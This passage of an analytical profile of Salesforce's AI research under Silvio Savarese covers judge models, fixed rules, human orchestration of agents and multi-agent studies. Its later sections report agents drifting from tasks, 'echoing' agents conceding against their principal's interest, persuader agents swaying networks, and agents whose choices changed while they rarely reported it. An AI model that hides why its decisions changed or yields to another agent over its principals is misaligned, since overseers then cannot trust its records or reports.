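He told Stack Overflow that the pilot had moved "from the 60-70% range to 84-88% coverage". The first range is an industry estimate of the share of healthcare contact-centre calls that are routine, not an earlier result from the pilot. The second is the coverage Salesforce reports for the pilot. Nobody has published how UCSF Health's agent performed before the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

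Coverage also differs from accuracy, since an agent could handle 88% of billing questions and get some of them wrong. Savarese did not say how many questions the pilot included, how many answers were correct, or whether a question counts as covered when a person had to help. Salesforce was more cautious in its announcement than he was. It gave the figure as "up to 88%" and attributed it to preliminary evaluations. It also quoted Sara Murray, UCSF Health's chief health AI officer, who said only that AI "can help" simplify billing.

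*Introducing eVerse* claims that the training raised success on enterprise tasks from 19% to 88%. It calls this "69% better performance", but the rise is 69 percentage points, which means the success rate more than quadrupled. Without knowing which tasks these were, a reader can't tell whether 19% was a fair starting point.

### Judge models and the turn to fixed rules

Savarese described two ways to keep an agent within bounds once it is working. One is a judge model, which can detect, for instance, that the agent has become rude. The other is "determinism", which means handing certain steps to ordinary software that follows fixed rules. He said the new release of Agentforce was already doing this.

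The same month, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on LLMs. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also "drifted" from their task when users asked about something else.

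Salesforce disputed that it was losing faith in LLMs. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told the trade site Salesforce Ben that the company wanted more control over agents and had always said "the LLM alone is not sufficient". In finance or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay" (Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*). Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) called fixed rules "a step forward" for AI. The commentary *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also disputed that the company was retreating.

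Salesforce did decide to let language models control less of an agent's work, and these replies dispute only the motive. Thattai's claim of continuity has some support, since Savarese had said in August that simply plugging an LLM into a business gives unsatisfactory results. But that doesn't contradict Parulekar, who was describing how much confidence people at Salesforce had lost over the year.

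The change makes good engineering sense. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it will complete a ten-step process only 35% of the time. If reliable software takes over eight of the steps, the figure rises to 81%. But the rules help only in situations that somebody foresaw, and the model still has to understand the request. If it mistakes a complaint for a refund request, the software will still issue the refund.

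The turn to fixed rules supports Savarese's view that language models were too inconsistent for business. It also shows that Salesforce wasn't relying on simulation alone to solve the problem. Koa later combined the two approaches, because its simulated conversations are based on specifications written in Agent Script, the language developers use to write the rules.

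## Podcasts and stage conversations: human control and agents that deal with each other

In podcasts and on stage, Savarese has talked more about questions that fixed rules alone can't settle: when an agent should stop and ask a person, who directs a group of agents, and what happens when an agent deals with someone else's agent.

### What people do while agents work

At Dreamforce in September 2024, Savarese told Asseo that a bad restaurant suggestion is annoying, but a business agent that carries out a plan wrongly could have "really devastating consequences". He wanted guardrails to keep agents within set limits. He also wanted agents to show users at critical points what they were trying to do, so users could stop them.

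The published summaries of the two podcasts he appeared on in 2024 don't quote him. According to the Tech Disruptors summary, he considers guardrails, and human checks on potentially unsafe output, crucial for business use. The Metacast summary lists responsible development and the risks and environmental impact of large models among the episode's topics.

Peter Schwartz, Salesforce's futurist, said on the same Dreamforce stage that agents would do much of their work unseen, so people wouldn't need to think about it. He also expected that people would need to step in frequently for quite some time. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because people who have stopped thinking about a task are unlikely to notice when an agent gets it wrong.

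Savarese gave his fullest account of human control a year later, at Dreamforce 2025. "The human becomes an orchestrator of those agents," he told Forward Future. People would set the direction, settle conflicts and unclear cases, and give the feedback that agents learn from. They would do this throughout the work, not only at its beginning and end. As tasks became more complex, an "orchestrator layer" of agents would help them by coordinating the other agents, much like the "director" he had imagined in 2023.

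Forward Future's article also raises the objection that workers who now process invoices might end up checking invoices that agents have processed, which is no less tedious. Savarese acknowledged the risk but said that people would contribute judgement. Whether they have time for that depends on how many cases agents refer to them. If each agent handles 1,000 requests a day and refers 5% of them, a person supervising one agent gets 50 cases a day, and a person supervising 20 gets 1,000.

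In a March 2026 opinion article for Fortune, *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn't solved yet*, Savarese and Niles (2026) argued that the threshold for human review should depend on a decision's consequences. Routine decisions would go ahead, while major contracts, large sums and questions of regulatory compliance would go to a person. Savarese's co-author, Sabastian Niles, is Salesforce's president and chief legal officer.

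This is more practical than relying on an agent's confidence in itself, which Savarese emphasised to Computer Weekly. A company can have ordinary software stop every refund above $500, however sure the agent is. But Savarese and Niles don't settle when the person should step in. One option they raise is a periodic audit after the agents have made a binding agreement. That would be much weaker than the human involvement throughout that Savarese described five months earlier.

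### Jobs

Savarese's main example of how agents change work is a product manager who needs a prototype for a customer meeting. The manager builds it by giving an agent several rounds of feedback instead of waiting for designers and developers. Forward Future's writer adds, in their own words, that this frees the developers for harder work, and concludes that agents are not about replacing people. The example doesn't guarantee either outcome, because if product managers need less of the developers' time, their employer can give the developers other work or employ fewer of them.

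Salesforce's support department is a test of this. Marc Benioff said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI meant it needed fewer people. The company gave a milder account, saying that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill every vacancy, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. Those transfers explain only part of the fall of about 4,000, and leaving vacancies unfilled also reduces the number of jobs.

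Savarese's account of human control is compatible with these cuts. He describes which decisions people would still make, and a company can keep people in charge of every difficult case while employing far fewer workers.

### Problems "at the system level"

Salesforce introduced AI Foundry at the March 2026 briefing, a programme in which its researchers work with customers and universities to turn research into products faster. Savarese said in the company's announcement that the problems that matter most to businesses are now "at the system level", where components have to work together accurately and reliably, rather than in the model. He named three trends for the coming year: simulation, agents that deal with other organisations' agents, and "ambient intelligence", meaning help that an agent offers without being asked.

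He also told reporters that the performance of models and agents "is fundamentally saturating", according to *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI*. This was wrong as a general claim, since models have continued to improve quickly. It was more plausible for long tasks and rare situations, which he said agents could learn to handle in simulations. The article says Salesforce calls this saturation "the scaling law", but elsewhere in AI research, scaling laws describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

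Three months later, researchers in Savarese's group tested one part of the system-level argument in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), though he is not an author. The paper compared a single agent, which answered each question five times and took the most common answer, with six systems that automatically design a team of agents for a task. On tests of science, mathematics, programming and web research, the automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much and usually did no better. The main exception was advanced mathematics with two of the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

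In many of the teams, the agents hardly collaborated. In one system, they agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases when they ran on GPT-5. In another, the agent that chose the final answer favoured the answers listed first. Three of the researchers had helped develop two of the six systems, which makes the negative result more credible.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a test that should suit a team of agents. Each of its 588 questions gives a month of share prices and some investors' trades, and the task is to find which investor could have reached a target profit or loss first or last. The researchers also designed a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a plan. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the arithmetic. Ordinary code assigns the work and compares the results.

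With GPT-5, the single agent scored 57.0%. The best automatic team scored 6 percentage points higher but cost nearly twice as much. The hand-designed team scored 96.5% and cost about the same as the single agent.

This supports Savarese's view that people should direct agents, but it counts against leaving the direction to an orchestrator agent that invents its own team. The team itself may not have produced the whole gain, because the hand-designed version also used ordinary code for the coordination and the final comparison, and the single agent had no such code. The researchers also designed the team for a test they had written, and a company's work is seldom so neatly divided.

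The results also show that the model still matters, and that a good system helps a good model much more than a weak one. The same hand-designed team raised the open model GPT-OSS only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and it didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding and calculating figures. On the standard tests, a single GPT-5 agent reliably beat the most sophisticated teams built on GPT-4o while processing less than half as much text.

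Outside evidence is mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same tools and cost accounting, and found that adding agents brought limited improvement. However, workflows that a system generated as it worked did best, which conflicts with Salesforce's poor results with automatic design. Salesforce (2026) lists its researchers' paper for the December NeurIPS conference under a narrower title that limits the "illusion" to automatically orchestrated teams.

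### Help that nobody asked for

With ambient intelligence, Savarese returns to his 2023 prediction of agents that act without prompts. At Dreamforce 2025 he described an agent that listens to a sales conversation and brings up facts about the customer as they become relevant. It could prepare with "sleep-time compute", working through likely questions in the background before anyone asks them. Forward Future's article extends the idea to augmented-reality glasses that show a salesperson the customer's mood during a pitch.

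At the AI Foundry briefing, he said agents would work this way "very soon, and already now", according to TechFinitive's *Salesforce launches AI Foundry as it doubles down on three “big bets”*. The evidence for "already now" was thin. Asseo cited Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's messaging product, but he praised its access to company knowledge, which a chatbot that waits for questions can also have. PISA, a sales assistant that joins meetings and offers information from customer records, was a closer example, but Salesforce's *AI Foundry* page still described it as an experiment as of November 2026.

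An agent that speaks up unasked has to judge when to keep quiet. Suppose a sales meeting contains 500 remarks, of which ten call for help. If the agent responds to all ten but also to 2% of the others, it will interrupt unnecessarily about ten times, and about half of its prompts will be useless. The salesperson must then sort good prompts from bad ones while talking to a customer. Salesforce has reason to be careful about this, because specialised training made the Koa model more likely to act when it had no suitable tool.

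### When one company's agent meets another's

In 2024, Savarese compared agents to the robots he had worked on at Stanford. He told Asseo that a robot needs a second plan if it can't find the eggs, just as an agent does if it can't find a flight. Both may face surroundings that work against them. A seller's agent is a harder obstacle than missing eggs, because it can adapt to what the buyer's agent does.

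Agents can already exchange messages through shared protocols such as A2A, which Google introduced. Savarese argued at the 2026 briefing that they also need common meanings and rules of conduct, which he called the "semantic level". In an example from Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, one agent uses "firm price" to mean that the price is final, but the other treats it as an opening bid.

Salesforce's researchers also describe a failure they call "echoing", in which two agents trained to be agreeable keep agreeing with each other. In their example, a customer's agent tries to return shoes that don't fit but ends up accepting a 25% restocking fee, keeping the shoes and perhaps buying a second pair. Neither Salesforce's article nor the Fortune piece that repeats the story says how often this happens.

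Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* reports a related problem in a study of 78,000 agents on a social platform for agents, where 65% of the agents' comments added nothing to the posts they answered. This is weak evidence about business negotiations, because agents on a social platform don't need to reach a deal.

Savarese and Niles looked for a remedy in the London Bankers' Clearing House of 1832, where clerks from 31 competing banks settled accounts every day. By their account it worked without regulation, because the others stopped dealing with any bank that broke the rules. They want four similar protections for agents:

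- a registered identity, and a reputation that builds up over thousands of dealings
- broad limits within which an agent may use judgement
- a named person who is accountable, and records of how each decision was made
- referral to a person when the stakes are high

Salesforce's experience with its own customer service gives some support to the case for broad limits. After an agent recommended a competitor's product, staff told it not to mention competitors. Within a day, the rule interfered when a customer asked how to connect Agentforce to Microsoft Teams. Staff replaced it with an instruction to keep Salesforce's interests in mind, according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (2025). But a broad instruction leaves more to the model's judgement, and two months later Salesforce executives were telling customers to rely less on that judgement. A refund limit should be a fixed rule,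 but an agent needs a broader instruction to deal tactfully with a competitor's customers.

Reputation is a less certain remedy. It takes time to earn, and Salesforce, itself an established organisation, acknowledges that reputation would give such organisations "a real head start" over technically capable newcomers. Salesforce also says it pioneered "agent cards", the machine-readable descriptions of an agent's abilities and authority that Google adopted for A2A.

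Savarese also wants negotiating agents to be consistent, and worries that the same negotiation can end differently when run twice. But some variation is useful, because if a seller's agent always drops its price after the third refusal, buyers' agents will learn to refuse three times. The seller needs its agent to be consistent about limits, such as its lowest acceptable price, more than about each move.

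### Persuasion and bargaining in tests

In December 2026, Venkit and colleagues reported three studies of how agents influence each other. In the first, they ran 4,400 simulations of a social network with 18 to 42 members, including one or two agents trying to change the others' views. One persuader could shift a whole network, because the agents it convinced repeated its argument to others. Adding a second persuader on the opposite side failed to restore balance, and 57.8% of the GPT-4o agents swung back and forth, about three times the rate with one persuader.

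The agents reported a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, although separate checks showed that their choices had changed. This is a problem for the records that Savarese and Niles want. A log of what an agent read and did would still be useful, but the agent's own explanation might leave out the message that changed its decision. The agent is also unlikely to call a person about a change that it doesn't report.

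The second study used 450 scenarios and six models that can interpret images. A seller's agent tried to move a buyer's agent away from its first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Adding product photos or community-style posts made sales persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone, while LinkedIn-style posts made the buyers' agents more sceptical. When the information was false, describing a misleading picture in words made the models more cautious, but showing them the picture made them easier to sway, which text-only safety tests would miss.

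A change of mind is not always a mistake, since the Tesla may be the better car for that buyer. The third study comes closer to measuring harm. Buyers' and sellers' agents bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. When Venkit and colleagues told agents about the other side's priorities, the agents identified those priorities with more than 70% accuracy but used this knowledge poorly. Sellers conceded the models and colours that buyers wanted, while the final price moved by less than $1,000. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

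This complicates part of Salesforce's plan, in which agents would find better deals by exploring what each side values. Knowing the other side's priorities wasn't enough, so the agents would also need a method for trading one term against another. Salesforce promises such a method but has not yet shown it working.

*AgenticPay* (2026), a study from outside the company, found similar weaknesses when it tested models on more than 110 negotiation tasks. It found large differences between models, systematic differences between the buyer's and seller's roles, and persistent trouble with long-term strategy. If two companies use agents of unequal skill, the one with the weaker agent may therefore lose money even when both agents follow every rule of conduct.

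### Regulation and severe risk

Savarese has raised more questions about regulation than he has answered. At Dreamforce 2024 he said people should be able to tell what AI has generated, and asked who would be accountable when two parties' agents conflict. He asked, "How will we regulate this type of scenario?" but did not propose a law or regulator.

Savarese and Niles later wrote that the legal frameworks for negotiating agents do not exist, which is too broad. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, already allows electronic agents to form a contract without anyone reviewing their actions. The harder legal questions concern agents that misread an offer or are manipulated. Savarese and Niles encourage companies to work with standards organisations and regulators, and say that those who help write the standards will have an advantage.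 Their historical model depended on private enforcement, but they also say that what courts would enforce influences private bargaining.

Savarese doesn't discuss severe AI risk, such as people losing control of very capable systems, in the 2024 Dreamforce transcript, the Forward Future article or the Fortune piece. The Fortune piece calls safety and alignment important, then presents negotiation as the coming challenge for business. In that piece, Niles, not Savarese, warns that many agents together can produce results nobody designed. Savarese's seat on the United Nations scientific panel doesn't show his position on these risks either, because the panel's job is to assess evidence.

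His own organisation now works on self-improving AI, which is central to debates about severe risk. By November 2026, Salesforce had added two areas to AI Foundry's original three. One is "operational intelligence", which includes forecasting demand at contact centres. The other is "self-evolving" AI, which includes systems that improve their own models and the software around them, as well as tools for automating AI research. Salesforce says it wants to bring these abilities into "trusted enterprise use cases", but does not specify in its description which changes a person would have to approve.
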